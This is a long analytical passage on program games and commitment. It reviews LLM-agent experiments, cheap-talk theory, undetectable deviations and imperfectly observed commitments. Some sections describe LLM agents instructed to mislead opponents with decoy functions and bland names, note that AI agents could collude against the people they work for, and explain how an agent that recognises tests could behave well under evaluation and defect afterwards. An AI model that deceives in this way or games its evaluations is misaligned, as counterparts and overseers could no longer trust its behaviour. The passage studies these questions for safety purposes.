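The instructions for deceptive agents said that the opponent would see their code in later rounds, and suggested misleading the opponent through the code's logic or presentation. Only these agents used feints (programs that seem designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency. The judge that counted the feints could read each agent's natural-language plan, which the opponent never saw. The count therefore measures attempts to deceive, whether or not they fooled the opponent.

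Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one such plan in full, from the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game. The agent had noticed that its opponent followed a simple greedy rule that ignored the other player's code. It planned to predict the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and pick the move with the best result. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move`, a comment describing the whole program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic", and helper functions with bland names.

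About all that remains of the planned disguise in the finished program is a helper named `score_after`. The program has no decoy and no comments, and the loop that predicts the opponent's move is not hidden. The prediction relies on the rule from the opponent's previous program. The new program receives the opponent's current code but never reads it, so the prediction could have been wrong if the opponent had changed its rule.

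Even a perfect disguise would have deceived the opponent only in a limited way, because the opponent would still have received the program that actually played. The program would have been written to be easy to misread, but a more careful reader, or one who ran the code, could have discovered what it did.

### Rewriting a program in answer to another

Lin and colleagues' method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, uses a language model (o4-mini in their experiments) to improve one player's program by rewriting it while the other player's stays fixed.

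1. Both players start with some program. The model receives the source code of player 2's program and writes a program for player 1.
2. The new program runs in a sandbox. If it crashes, the error message goes back to the model.
3. If it runs, it plays several episodes against player 2's program, and the model receives a record of the moves and rewards.
4. A tool called TextGrad turns this feedback into changes to the model's prompt, and the model writes a new version. This repeats a set number of times.
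5. The players swap roles, so that player 1's program stays fixed while the model rewrites player 2's.

At the end, the method returns whichever pair of programs earned the highest combined reward along the way.

Lin and colleagues tried this on three small games in which both players receive the same payoff. The Climbing Game shows why reading code helps. Each entry is the payoff each player receives.

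| | Other plays 0 | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Play 1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Play 2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both players want the payoff of 11, but action 0 earns -30 if the other plays 1. Suppose the other plays 0 with probability $p$ and otherwise plays 1. Action 0 then earns $11p - 30(1-p)$ on average and action 2 earns $6(1-p)$, so action 0 is better only if $p$ is above 36/47, or about 77%. A player who has read the other's program and seen that it always plays 0 knows that $p$ is 1.

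The method immediately reached the maximum combined reward of 22 in this game and found the best outcome in the other two games within one update. It did less well in a foraging game on a five-by-five grid, where two players have to load each piece of food together. Single episodes came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable and dropped in later steps, and some steps produced code that would not run. The method returned the programs from step 16.

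Lin and colleagues print the final programs from one run of the Climbing Game. Each has one line of code and always plays 0. One also contains the comment "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." The comment has no effect when the program runs, and the next update could have replaced the line of code below it. Neither program takes the other's code as input, but Lin and colleagues point out that a program in their method still depends on its opponent's code, because the model read that code before writing the program.

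That dependence is too weak to support cooperation where players are tempted to defect. Two programs that always play 0 are a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary Climbing Game, since a player who switches alone gets −30 or 0. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to any fixed program that can't read its opponent is to defect. If both players began as unconditional cooperators, an ideal version of the method would first turn player 1 into a defector, for a combined payoff of 2, and then player 2, for a combined payoff of 0. It would return the first of these pairs, in which player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets −1. Lin and colleagues justify sharing raw code in fully cooperative tasks, where nobody gains by deceiving, and in zero-sum games where a system trains against itself.

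### Strategies in plain language

By August 2026, Glass had replaced programs with strategies written in ordinary English. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, he argues that a practical entrant today would send the opponent's code to an AI agent and act on its summary, so the players might as well submit the summaries. In his tournament, a language model reads two strategies and decides, on behalf of one player, whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all. Every strategy takes both roles against every other strategy and against itself.

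Glass uses a logarithmic scale for the value of the money, so receiving a share adds about five times as much value as giving one takes away. Mirror, which shares if and only if its opponent would share with it, scored highest of nine strategies, with 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored 40.4.

When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are equally consistent with the text. Löb's theorem settles this kind of question for two DupocBots, but here the judging model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose to share. Glass attributes this choice to the arena rather than the strategy. Some of the cooperation therefore comes from the model that interprets the documents.

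Glass checked how much the choice of model matters by having two other models judge the same 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 79 and Claude Fable 5 in 78. That is impressive agreement for plain English, but it also means that the text alone doesn't determine the action in a few pairings. In eight of Fable 5's rounds, which Glass marks in his data, a safety filter rejected one of the documents and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. A player who had read only the documents could not have known that a different model was deciding.

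Glass argues that nobody in his game can deviate unobserved, because the model computes each decision from the submitted document. This is true of the tournament, where he feeds the documents to the model himself. In his motivating story, a powerful civilisation meets a weaker one in space and studies its strategy, but nobody makes the stronger side act on its own document.

### The author and the program

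In all these experiments, a player reads a program written by a person or a model, but doesn't read the author itself. Either can change without the other. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model with fixed weights writes a series of programs, revising each based on its results. All the agents run the same program at any one time, but it receives each agent's number as input, so identical copies can take on different jobs, such as cleaning or gathering.

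Suppose that a cooperative and a deceptive agent in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment both submit the same tit-for-tat program. Their opponent reads identical text and can rely on it for the ten rounds of that game, because neither agent can intervene while the program runs. In the next meta-round, each agent writes another program under instructions that the opponent has never seen. The first program accurately describes play in one game but doesn't reveal whether a cooperative or a deceptive agent will write the next one.

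Within a game, agents can rely on the code they read because the experimenters' software, like Tennenholtz's shared computer, runs exactly the code each agent submitted. An agent instructed to deceive could choose misleading names, but it could not show one file and run another. The absence of false listings in the results is therefore no evidence that agents would be honest about their code if they could misrepresent it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this perfect transparency among their study's limitations and say it may overstate what agents would know outside a controlled experiment.

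Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers program games a natural model for AI agents that do business with each other, and warns that such agents could also collude against the people they work for. Both claims depend on agents being able to understand each other's code, and the experiments give decent evidence that they can, at least for short programs. Both also depend on the code governing what the agents do, and the experiments give no evidence that it does. Duclaux and colleagues expect much less openness in practice. One agent may be able to send questions to another without seeing its weights, or may know only that both belong to the same family of models.

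Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner introduce their work with examples of agents that control a bank account or negotiate supply contracts. A language model that makes those decisions itself has no short program to show. To get the benefits of a program game, it would have to give such a program control of the account and be unable to take it back while the program ran.

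## A displayed program that nothing ties to the running one

An agent that shows the other side a short program but keeps control of its own account can run a different one. Tennenholtz's shared computer prevents this. Without it, each player sends a *listing*, the text of its displayed program, and then runs whatever it likes on its own machine.

### Why the listing carries no information

If player 1 sends the text of DupocBot but runs a program that always defects, a player 2 who really runs DupocBot cooperates and gets −1, while player 1 gets 3.

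Player 2 might treat the listing as evidence instead of proof, but how strong that evidence is depends on who would send the listing. Player 1 gains 3 from player 2's cooperation whatever program it is running, since a cooperator gets 2 instead of −1 and a defector gets 3 instead of 0. Players who mean to cooperate and players who mean to defect therefore send the same listing, the one most likely to get player 2 to cooperate.

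Suppose a share $q$ of all players run a program that actually cooperates. Everyone sends the same listing, so the share among senders is still $q$, and player 2 learns nothing from the listing. Whatever $q$ is, defecting still gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, as in the plain game. Even a player who fully trusts the other's listing does better by defecting, because the other player sees only the listing they were sent, which can still show a cooperative program. Both players defect and get 0, the same as if they had sent nothing.

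Economists call such a message *cheap talk*. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as a message that is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. The paper uses two tests for whether a listener should believe such a message. It is *self-signaling* if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the sender has a reason to do what it announced. "I will cooperate" fails both tests in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A defector wants the other player to believe it as much as a cooperator does, and a player who is believed still gains 1 by defecting.

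Cheap talk can convey information when interests overlap. Farrell and Rabin give the example of an employer who wants to put able applicants in a demanding job and the rest in an easier one. If less able applicants would hate the demanding job, everyone tells the truth and the employer can believe them. But if everyone wants the demanding job, everyone claims to be able and the employer learns nothing.

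Crawford and Sobel analysed the cases in between in 1982. Suppose ability ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and each applicant wants the employer to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Exact claims won't work, because applicants would add 0.1, and if the employer subtracted 0.1 they would add 0.2. But two vague messages can work, with applicants below 0.3 saying "low" and the others saying "high". The employer then infers the group averages, 0.15 and 0.65. An applicant at exactly 0.3 wants the employer to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those averages, so either message suits them equally. Everyone below 0.3 prefers "low" and everyone above it prefers "high", so nobody gains by lying. The cutoff falls as applicants want to exaggerate more. When they want to exaggerate by 0.25, it reaches zero and the employer learns nothing from the messages.

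Vague messages don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the sender wants the other player to believe the same thing whatever the truth is.

### Where an unverified message can help

In the Climbing Game, where both players get 11 if both play 0, one of Lin and colleagues' programs contained a comment promising to cooperate. The program doesn't have to follow the comment, but a reader has good reason to believe it. Once a player has announced 0 and been believed, playing 0 gets them 11, while playing anything else gets them −30 or 0. The message is both self-signaling and self-committing, so nobody needs to check the code.

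Even here, the listener could ignore every message. The sender would then lose nothing by talking nonsense, and if the sender does talk nonsense, the listener is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin think this prediction is absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They expect listeners to start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

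But coordination alone doesn't make a message credible. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag, which takes both of them, or rabbits, which either can catch alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, since a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag gets 9 by hunting stag too and 8 by hunting rabbits. Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the sender wants the other hunter to believe this message whatever the sender intends. A hunter who plans to catch rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 otherwise. So the message is not self-signaling, and Aumann concluded that it conveys no information about what the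 sender will do. The listener also risks a lot by believing it, because hunting stag makes sense only if the chance that the other hunter does so is at least 7/8.

Farrell and Rabin found this argument strong but suspected that talking would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on students in Barcelona, who played in pairs for money, with one player in each pair sending a written message. One version used the payoffs above multiplied by ten. Senders announced stag in 89 of 90 rounds, and both players hunted stag in 77 of them, or 86%. Without messages, both did so 17% of the time.

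Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same message forms. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time, but only 10% of all moves were cooperative. The students were willing to break a written promise when it paid, and the receivers mostly expected them to.

The stag hunt results that seem to contradict Aumann depend on the procedure. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's objection is much stronger if the sender chooses a move before a message. When Charness had senders do this, behaviour came closer to Aumann's prediction, though it varied a lot between groups. Clark and colleagues, who let both players send messages, also found that messages had a weaker effect in a game of Aumann's type. According to Charness, their players announced the better equilibrium 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Clark and colleagues conclude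 in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers the other to make a particular move.

The order matters for software too. An agent that already has its running program when it writes its listing is like the senders who had already moved. Its listing deserves less trust than the stag hunters' promises, even in a game where both sides want to coordinate.

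### Undetectable deviations

A false listing is one of many ways to change a program without the other side noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result that covers all of them. In their model, each program receives an observation of the other program instead of its text. The observation is represented as a probability distribution over the programs that the opponent might have submitted. When player 1 submits $p$, player 2's program observes $\tau_2(p)$, and when player 2 submits $q$, player 1's program observes $\tau_1(q)$. $\tau_2(p)$ identifies $p$ exactly if player 2's program learns everything, and is the same for every $p$ if it learns nothing.

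Player 1 has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program $p$ it might submit, every observation $\mu$ its program might receive and every action $x$, there is a program $p'$ such that

1. $\tau_2(p') = \tau_2(p)$, so player 2's program cannot tell $p'$ from $p$, and
2. $\mathrm{run}(p' \,\|\, \mu) = x$, so $p'$ takes action $x$ when it observes $\mu$.

Unverified listings meet this definition. We can treat each submission as a pair, a listing and a running program, of which the opponent observes only the listing. Player 1 can then reach any action $x$ by keeping the listing and swapping the running program for one that always outputs $x$.

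Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that nobody chooses at random among programs or actions.) All the extra equilibria that Tennenholtz found disappear.

1. Take any pure program equilibrium $(p, q)$, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the resulting actions. Player 1's program observes $\mu = \tau_1(q)$.
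2. Let $x$ be player 1's best reply to $a_2$ in the original game. By the definition, there is a program $p'$ that looks the same as $p$ to player 2's program and plays $x$ when it observes $\mu$.
3. Suppose player 1 switches to $p'$. Player 2's program observes what it observed before, so it still plays $a_2$. Player 1 now gets the payoff of $x$ against $a_2$.
4. Since $(p, q)$ is an equilibrium, this switch cannot pay. So $a_1$ already does as well against $a_2$ as the best reply $x$.
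5. The same argument for player 2 shows that $a_2$ is a best reply to $a_1$. The two actions are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game.
6. In the other direction, take any pure Nash equilibrium and let each player submit a program that always plays its part. Neither program reacts to anything, so switching programs can only change the switching player's own action, and that doesn't pay.

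In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only outcome left is mutual defection. Cooperation fails at step 3. Text matching worked because a player could not change its move without changing the text its opponent read, but an undetectable deviation lets the player change its move while that text stays the same.

Steps 1 to 4 use only player 1's ability to deviate, so a player who can deviate undetectably plays a best reply in every pure equilibrium, even if the other player can't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such player is enough to prevent cooperation. That player defects, and the other then defects too, since it can always submit a program that ignores its input and defects, which yields at least 0 instead of −1. Verifying only one agent's code therefore has no benefit in this game.

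Even a million lines of accurate code are no help if the decision to cooperate depends on a line that the agent can change unseen. Duclaux and colleagues compare their result to Holmström's (1979) principle from contract economics, that an extra signal about a worker can improve the worker's contract only if it adds information about what the worker did. Observations that are right most of the time are an intermediate case, because an agent that deviates runs some risk of discovery.

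Under the theorem, messages can still be useful in games with several Nash equilibria. Both outcomes of the stag hunt remain possible, and a message may affect which one the hunters reach. Players can also use random messages to choose between equilibria. Farrell and Rabin describe a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see an opera or a prize fight. Each can say "odd" or "even" at random, and they go to the opera if the words match and to the fight if they don't. The two outings are then equally likely, and neither person gains by going elsewhere alone. Unverified messages can help players choose among agreements they already have reason to keep, but mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't one of these.

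### What tests on chosen inputs reveal

If nobody can trust the listing, a reader could test the agent itself. In *black-box testing*, the tester feeds the agent inputs and records its outputs without seeing the code or weights. Unlike a listing, these outputs are the agent's real behaviour, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that the agent can still deviate undetectably on every input outside the test set.

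Suppose a tester tries an agent on 1,000 inputs and cooperates with it only if it cooperates on all of them. An agent that recognises the tests can cooperate on all 1,000, then defect in the actual game and get 3. A million tests would give the same result. The collapse argument requires a deviation only at the input the agent faces in the actual game, so it holds even if the agent cooperates on every other input.

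Now suppose the agent cannot tell the test from the real game. The tester runs the agent once and copies whatever it does, as the $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot does with a simulated opponent. As in that case, the agent does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 2. So a single test can deter defection if the agent can't recognise it, but recognisable tests can't, no matter how many the tester runs.

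A tester outside the agent's machine has a harder job, because the test must match the real interaction in everything the agent can observe, including the sums at stake, the identity of the other party and any records it can look up. Duclaux and colleagues say the practical form of this problem is *evaluation awareness*, researchers' term for an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Even if the agent can't recognise the tests, an operator who can could send them to a cooperative program and use another program for real interactions.

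### Disclosing private information on conditions

In the cases so far, a player could hide only its program. Players often know other facts that their opponents don't, such as how strong an army is or what a buyer would pay. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies commitments that reveal such facts only if the other side has made a suitable commitment too.

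In their main example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 2 is strong or weak with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. In a war, country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and fighting costs each side 0.1. War is therefore worth 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one.

Country 1 makes a single offer. Offering 0.7 guarantees peace and leaves country 1 with 0.3. Offering 0.3 leaves it with 0.7 if country 2 is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.1 to country 1 if country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.4. So country 1 offers 0.3, and a strong country 2 fights.

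Country 2 cannot prevent this by saying that it is strong, since a weak country would say so too. It could admit inspectors, but they would also discover the location of a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. A strong country 2 has no reason to let them in. Once country 1 knew that country 2 was strong, it would offer 0.7, which is only what the war is worth to country 2, and country 2 would also suffer the attack.

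A conditional commitment can solve the problem. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to attack the weak point and to offer it 0.75 if country 2 is strong or 0.35 if it is weak. Country 2 then does better either way, and country 1 averages 0.45 instead of 0.4.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player, knowing its own private information, at least what it could get while the others punished it. Each player's commitment device discloses that player's private information to those who submitted the agreed devices and withholds it from anyone who didn't. If all the devices match, everyone plays the agreed actions. If one player deviates, the others still share their information with each other and use it to punish that player. Requiring devices to match exactly is as brittle as requiring texts to match,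 so DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend the $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot to disclose information and respond to what other programs do. A player can gain by deviating from this version, but with $\epsilon = 0.01$ the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

The theorem relies on verification in two places. First, disclosures of private information must be true. A player may reveal its exact type (here, its strength and the location of its weak point) or reveal nothing, but it cannot claim a different type. Second, the devices that players read must be the ones that determine the players' actions and disclosures.

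If disclosures could be false, a weak country 2 would pose as a strong one and collect 0.75 instead of 0.35. Any division that guaranteed peace would then have to give a weak country as much as a strong one. Forges's 2013 theorem, which covers commitments without verified disclosure, includes only payoffs that are *incentive compatible*, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their type. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that this requirement rules out every efficient arrangement in some bargaining problems.

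If the devices could be false, it would be dangerous for country 2 to disclose the truth. Country 1 could display a device that rules out the attack, wait for the inspectors to report, and then attack the weak point. Country 2 would have done better to reveal nothing. If country 2 expected this deception, it would keep the inspectors out, and the two sides would be back at war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton count it as a practical obstacle that an agent has to demonstrate that the code it shared governs its behaviour. They also note that showing source code may reveal private information stored in it. One of their suggestions is for each agent to place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act outside the box. The copies report only what the devices would do and disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything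 more. This would protect the agents' secrets, but an agent outside the box could still run code that differs from its copy's.

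## A commitment that is read with errors

A reader learns nothing about the running program from a false listing, but many readings are more informative. A reader who studies an agent's code or watches it behave may be right most of the time. A reading that is 99% accurate may support nearly as much cooperation as a perfect one, depending largely on whether the reader is free to dismiss a surprising reading as a mistake.

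### A leader whose move is seen imperfectly

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) studied a simple case in which a leader commits to an action and a follower reads it before choosing. The table gives the payoffs from his example, with the leader's first, as set out in Turocy's *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (2016). The letters refer to Stackelberg's model of competing firms, where one firm moves first, and Cournot's, where both move at once.

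| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader faces the same temptation as a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because C gives it 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower wants to match the leader. If both move at once, the leader plays C, so the follower does too, and each gets 4.

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader can do better by committing to S. The follower then plays S too, and the leader gets 5, whereas if the leader plays C, the follower plays C and the leader gets 4.

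Now suppose that the follower sometimes reads S as C, or C as S.

1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S for certain. The follower then expects S.
2. A follower who reads "C" knows that readings are sometimes wrong and is sure that the leader played S. The follower concludes that this reading is an error and plays S anyway.
3. The follower now plays S after either reading, so the leader can switch to C and get 6 instead of 5. The supposed equilibrium fails.
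4. If the leader plays C for certain, the follower plays C after either reading. Switching to S would give the leader 3 instead of 4, so this is an equilibrium.

The only equilibrium without random choices is therefore C, C, as if the follower had seen nothing. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the error rate, so an error in one reading out of a million has the same effect as one in ten. This differs from the case of undetectable deviations, because here the follower almost always sees the change but attributes it to a reading error.

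### A leader who is not quite predictable

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. If the leader sometimes plays C, a follower who reads "C" has a reason to believe it.

Suppose 10% of readings are wrong and the leader plays S with probability 0.9. In 100 games, the leader plays S about 90 times, and the follower misreads 9 of these as C. The leader plays C about 10 times, and the follower reads 9 of these correctly. So when the follower reads "C", the leader is equally likely to have played either move. Failing to match lowers the follower's payoff by 1 in both cases, so the follower is willing to play either action. When the follower reads "S", the leader almost certainly played S, so the follower plays S.

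The leader must also be willing to play either action. Let the follower play S with probability $\beta$ after reading "C". If the leader plays S, the follower plays S with probability $0.9 + 0.1\beta$. If the leader plays C, the follower plays S with probability $0.1 + 0.9\beta$. The follower's choice of S is worth 2 to the leader, and the leader saves 1 by playing C, so the two options are equally good when

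$$2\,[(0.9 + 0.1\beta) - (0.1 + 0.9\beta)] = 1,$$

which gives $\beta = 0.375$. The follower then plays S with probability 0.9375 when the leader does, and the leader gets $3 + 2 \times 0.9375 = 4.875$. That is only 0.125 less than with perfect observation.

For an error rate $\epsilon$, the same steps give a leader who plays S with probability $1-\epsilon$ and gets

$$5 - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

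With 1% errors, this is about 4.99. As Turocy shows, the equilibrium needs an accuracy of at least 75%, where the leader still gets 4.5. (A reading that is wrong at least 75% of the time works equally well, because the follower can assume the opposite.)

In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found a similar result for games with more leaders and followers. Unless the payoffs contain special coincidences, small errors always leave at least one outcome of the error-free game nearly unchanged.

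This reply restores the possibility of commitment but doesn't guarantee it. The equilibrium at C, C remains, and so does another random equilibrium in which the leader plays S only 10% of the time and gets 4.125. In Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players select among equilibria, they choose the equilibrium with high commitment. The follower also has to play S exactly 37.5% of the time after reading "C", but is indifferent and so has no reason to prefer that figure to any other.

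### What people do

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested these predictions with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They paid the students in German marks, using payoffs with the same equilibria as Bagwell's example. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. The follower saw only the outside before choosing, and opened the envelope afterwards.

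Forty students played each of three versions for five rounds. Half of them were leaders, and nobody met the same opponent twice. Another 22 students played ten rounds with a 10% error rate. The table shows how many leaders committed to S.

| Version | Leaders | S in the first round | S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, 5 rounds | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% errors, 5 rounds | 20 | 13 | 19 |
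| 10% errors, 5 rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10% errors, 10 rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

With 10% errors, the apparent support for Bagwell in the first round did not last. Leaders learned that followers mostly believed what they read, so committing to S was profitable. Bagwell's equilibrium requires followers who read "S" to answer with C every time, but in the sessions with errors they did so in only 16 of 212 cases.

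Leaders committed less often with perfect observation than with 1% errors. Huck and Müller suspect that some students in the simpler version got bored and switched for variety.

The leaders' final choices are statistically consistent with the high-commitment equilibrium, in which they play S with probability 0.99 or 0.9. The evidence about followers is weaker, because the theory's most unusual prediction concerns followers who read "C", and few did in the later rounds. The simplest explanation of the data is that followers treated the reading as the truth, which makes commitment work without precise randomising. A reader that reasons about its own error rate and the leader's incentives could therefore make commitment harder.

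### Paying to look

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) recounts a 2004 result by Várdy about a follower who can observe the leader's move with perfect accuracy, but only by paying a fee. Commitment then has no value in any equilibrium without random choices, however small the fee. A follower who is certain that the leader will play S has no reason to pay to check, and a leader whom nobody checks plays C.

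Random checks can help here too. With Bagwell's payoffs and a fee of 0.05, suppose the leader plays S 95% of the time and the follower looks half the time, playing S whenever it doesn't look. Looking gains the follower 1 in the 5% of games where the leader plays C, an average gain of 0.05, equal to the fee. The leader gets 5 by playing S and also averages 5 by playing C, getting 4 if the follower looks and 6 if it doesn't. Neither player gains by changing strategy, and the leader keeps the full benefit of commitment. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) presents an equilibrium that also preserves this benefit, in a contest where the follower chooses how much precision to buy.

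Random checks don't restore the value of commitment in every game. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy show that in many standard games, including common models of quantity or price competition between firms, a small fee for looking leaves equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not look at all. They also find that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational and sometimes make mistakes.

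Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer doubt that anyone is ever certain enough for the fragile results to apply. A follower who has even slight doubts about the leader's rationality or preferences would pay something to look, and the prospect of being seen gives the leader a reason to commit. This seems right for small fees, but a follower with very slight doubts will pay very little, and verifying a large program could easily cost more.

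They also consider a follower that sees the move perfectly with probability $s$ and otherwise sees nothing, while the leader doesn't know which happened. Suppose the payoffs are Bagwell's and the follower plays S when it sees nothing. The leader then gets 5 from S and $4s + 6(1-s)$ from C, so committing to S for certain is an equilibrium whenever $s$ is at least one half.

If the leader doesn't randomise, a follower that gets no reading half the time can support a commitment that a follower with 99% accurate readings cannot. The first follower knows when it has no reading, and it can trust any reading it does get, even a surprising one. This is a reason for a program that inspects code to use a method that sometimes answers "don't know" rather than one that always answers and is occasionally wrong.

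### A reader who is committed too

Bagwell's follower can ignore a reading without the leader knowing. In a program game, the rule for responding to a reading is part of the program, so the other player reads it too.

Take two copies of Tennenholtz's text-matching program, $M$, and suppose each reading is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. A copy sometimes mistakes its twin for a different program, and sometimes mistakes a different program for its twin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, the other player's cooperation is worth 3 and one's own costs 1. Each copy cooperates with probability $1-\epsilon$, so each player expects

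$$3(1-\epsilon) - (1-\epsilon) = 2(1-\epsilon).$$

A player who switches to any other program gets cooperation only when the remaining copy of $M$ misreads that program, so the player can expect at most $3\epsilon$, which it gets by always defecting. If $\epsilon$ is at most 40%, submitting $M$ is at least as good as switching. With 10% errors, $M$ earns 1.8 and the best alternative earns 0.3.

This equilibrium needs no random choices by the players and tolerates large errors. Bagwell's argument fails at step 2, because a player who edits $M$ to ignore surprising readings has changed the text that the other copy reads. Commitment by the reader therefore matters more here than very accurate reading. But the calculation assumes that every other program has the same chance of passing for $M$. An opponent that can study the reader's mistakes will look for a text that passes much more often. If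 it finds one that always passes, it gets 3 from each copy that cooperates with it.

### Recognising a cooperative disposition

Philosophers reached a similar problem by thinking about people. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a *constrained maximiser*, someone who cooperates with people they expect to cooperate and defects against the rest. A *straightforward maximiser* defects whenever doing so is to their advantage. Gauthier wanted to show that a self-interested person has reason to acquire a moral disposition and then act on it, even when they would gain more by breaking an agreement.

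Constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them if everyone's disposition were visible, but straightforward maximisers would do better if dispositions were hidden. Gauthier considered people *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

To work out how well constrained maximisers must judge others, let $r$ be their share of the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability $p$, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward maximiser mistakes it for a cooperator with probability $q$, and otherwise both defect. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, the averages are as follows.

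1. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability $r$ and gets 2 if they recognise each other. With probability $1-r$ it meets a straightforward maximiser, and it gets −1 if it is fooled. Its average payoff is $2rp - (1-r)q$.
2. A straightforward maximiser gains only by fooling a constrained one, which pays 3. Its average payoff is $3rq$.
3. The constrained maximiser does better if $2rp - (1-r)q > 3rq$. Collecting the terms in $q$ gives $2rp > (1+2r)q$, or

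$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1+2r}{2r}.$$

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than twice as often as they are fooled to come out ahead. This ratio must exceed 6 if they are 10% of the population and 51 if they are 1%, because rare cooperators seldom meet one another and so have few chances to make up for being exploited. If they recognise each other with probability $p = 0.9$ and are fooled with probability $q = 0.1$, they come out ahead once they exceed 6.25% of the population. If the ratio is 1.5 or less, they never come out ahead.

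The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in *Playing Fair* (1994) that nothing makes dispositions visible. If looking cooperative brings rewards, a self-interested person should look cooperative and defect. Binmore called the assumption that players can see each other's dispositions the transparent disposition fallacy. Making that assumption also replaces the Prisoner's Dilemma with a different game, in which defecting may no longer be the best choice.

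The best reply is that Gauthier's argument requires only that $p/q$ stay above a threshold, not full visibility. Whether the ratio stays above it is an empirical question about the people or machines involved. Gauthier also pointed out that constrained maximisers have a reason to get better at detecting pretenders.

But pretenders have just as much reason to get better at pretending, so nobody can treat $p$ and $q$ as fixed. If a pretender looks exactly like a constrained maximiser, $q$ is at least as large as $p$, and the condition fails for every value of $r$. Binmore seems right that cooperation needs something that keeps imitation difficult. Gauthier's inequality shows how difficult imitation must be, but not what would make it so.

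### How transparent programs must be

Duclaux and colleagues repeated their eight-program simulations with imperfect reading. The eight include DupocBot, CupodBot, TitForTatBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Each program received a probability for each of the eight, with higher probabilities for those that resembled its actual opponent. Resemblance meant acting alike against the eight programs in one set of simulations, and having similarly structured code in the other.

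Each program worked out whether it would cooperate with each candidate if that candidate were certain to be its opponent, then added up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with. It cooperated if the total reached a threshold called its *caution*, so a program with a caution of 0.8 cooperated if the total was at least 80%. Under this rule, DupocBot is no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation, because its proofs are about the candidates on the list and the actual opponent may be one it would have rejected.

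Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. To calculate it, they treat all eight programs as equally likely and draw a signal, the name of one program, using the probabilities on the list. Singling out one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, the answers to three yes-or-no questions. If $H$ is the average uncertainty left after the signal, in bits, then

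$$t = 1 - \frac{H}{3}.$$

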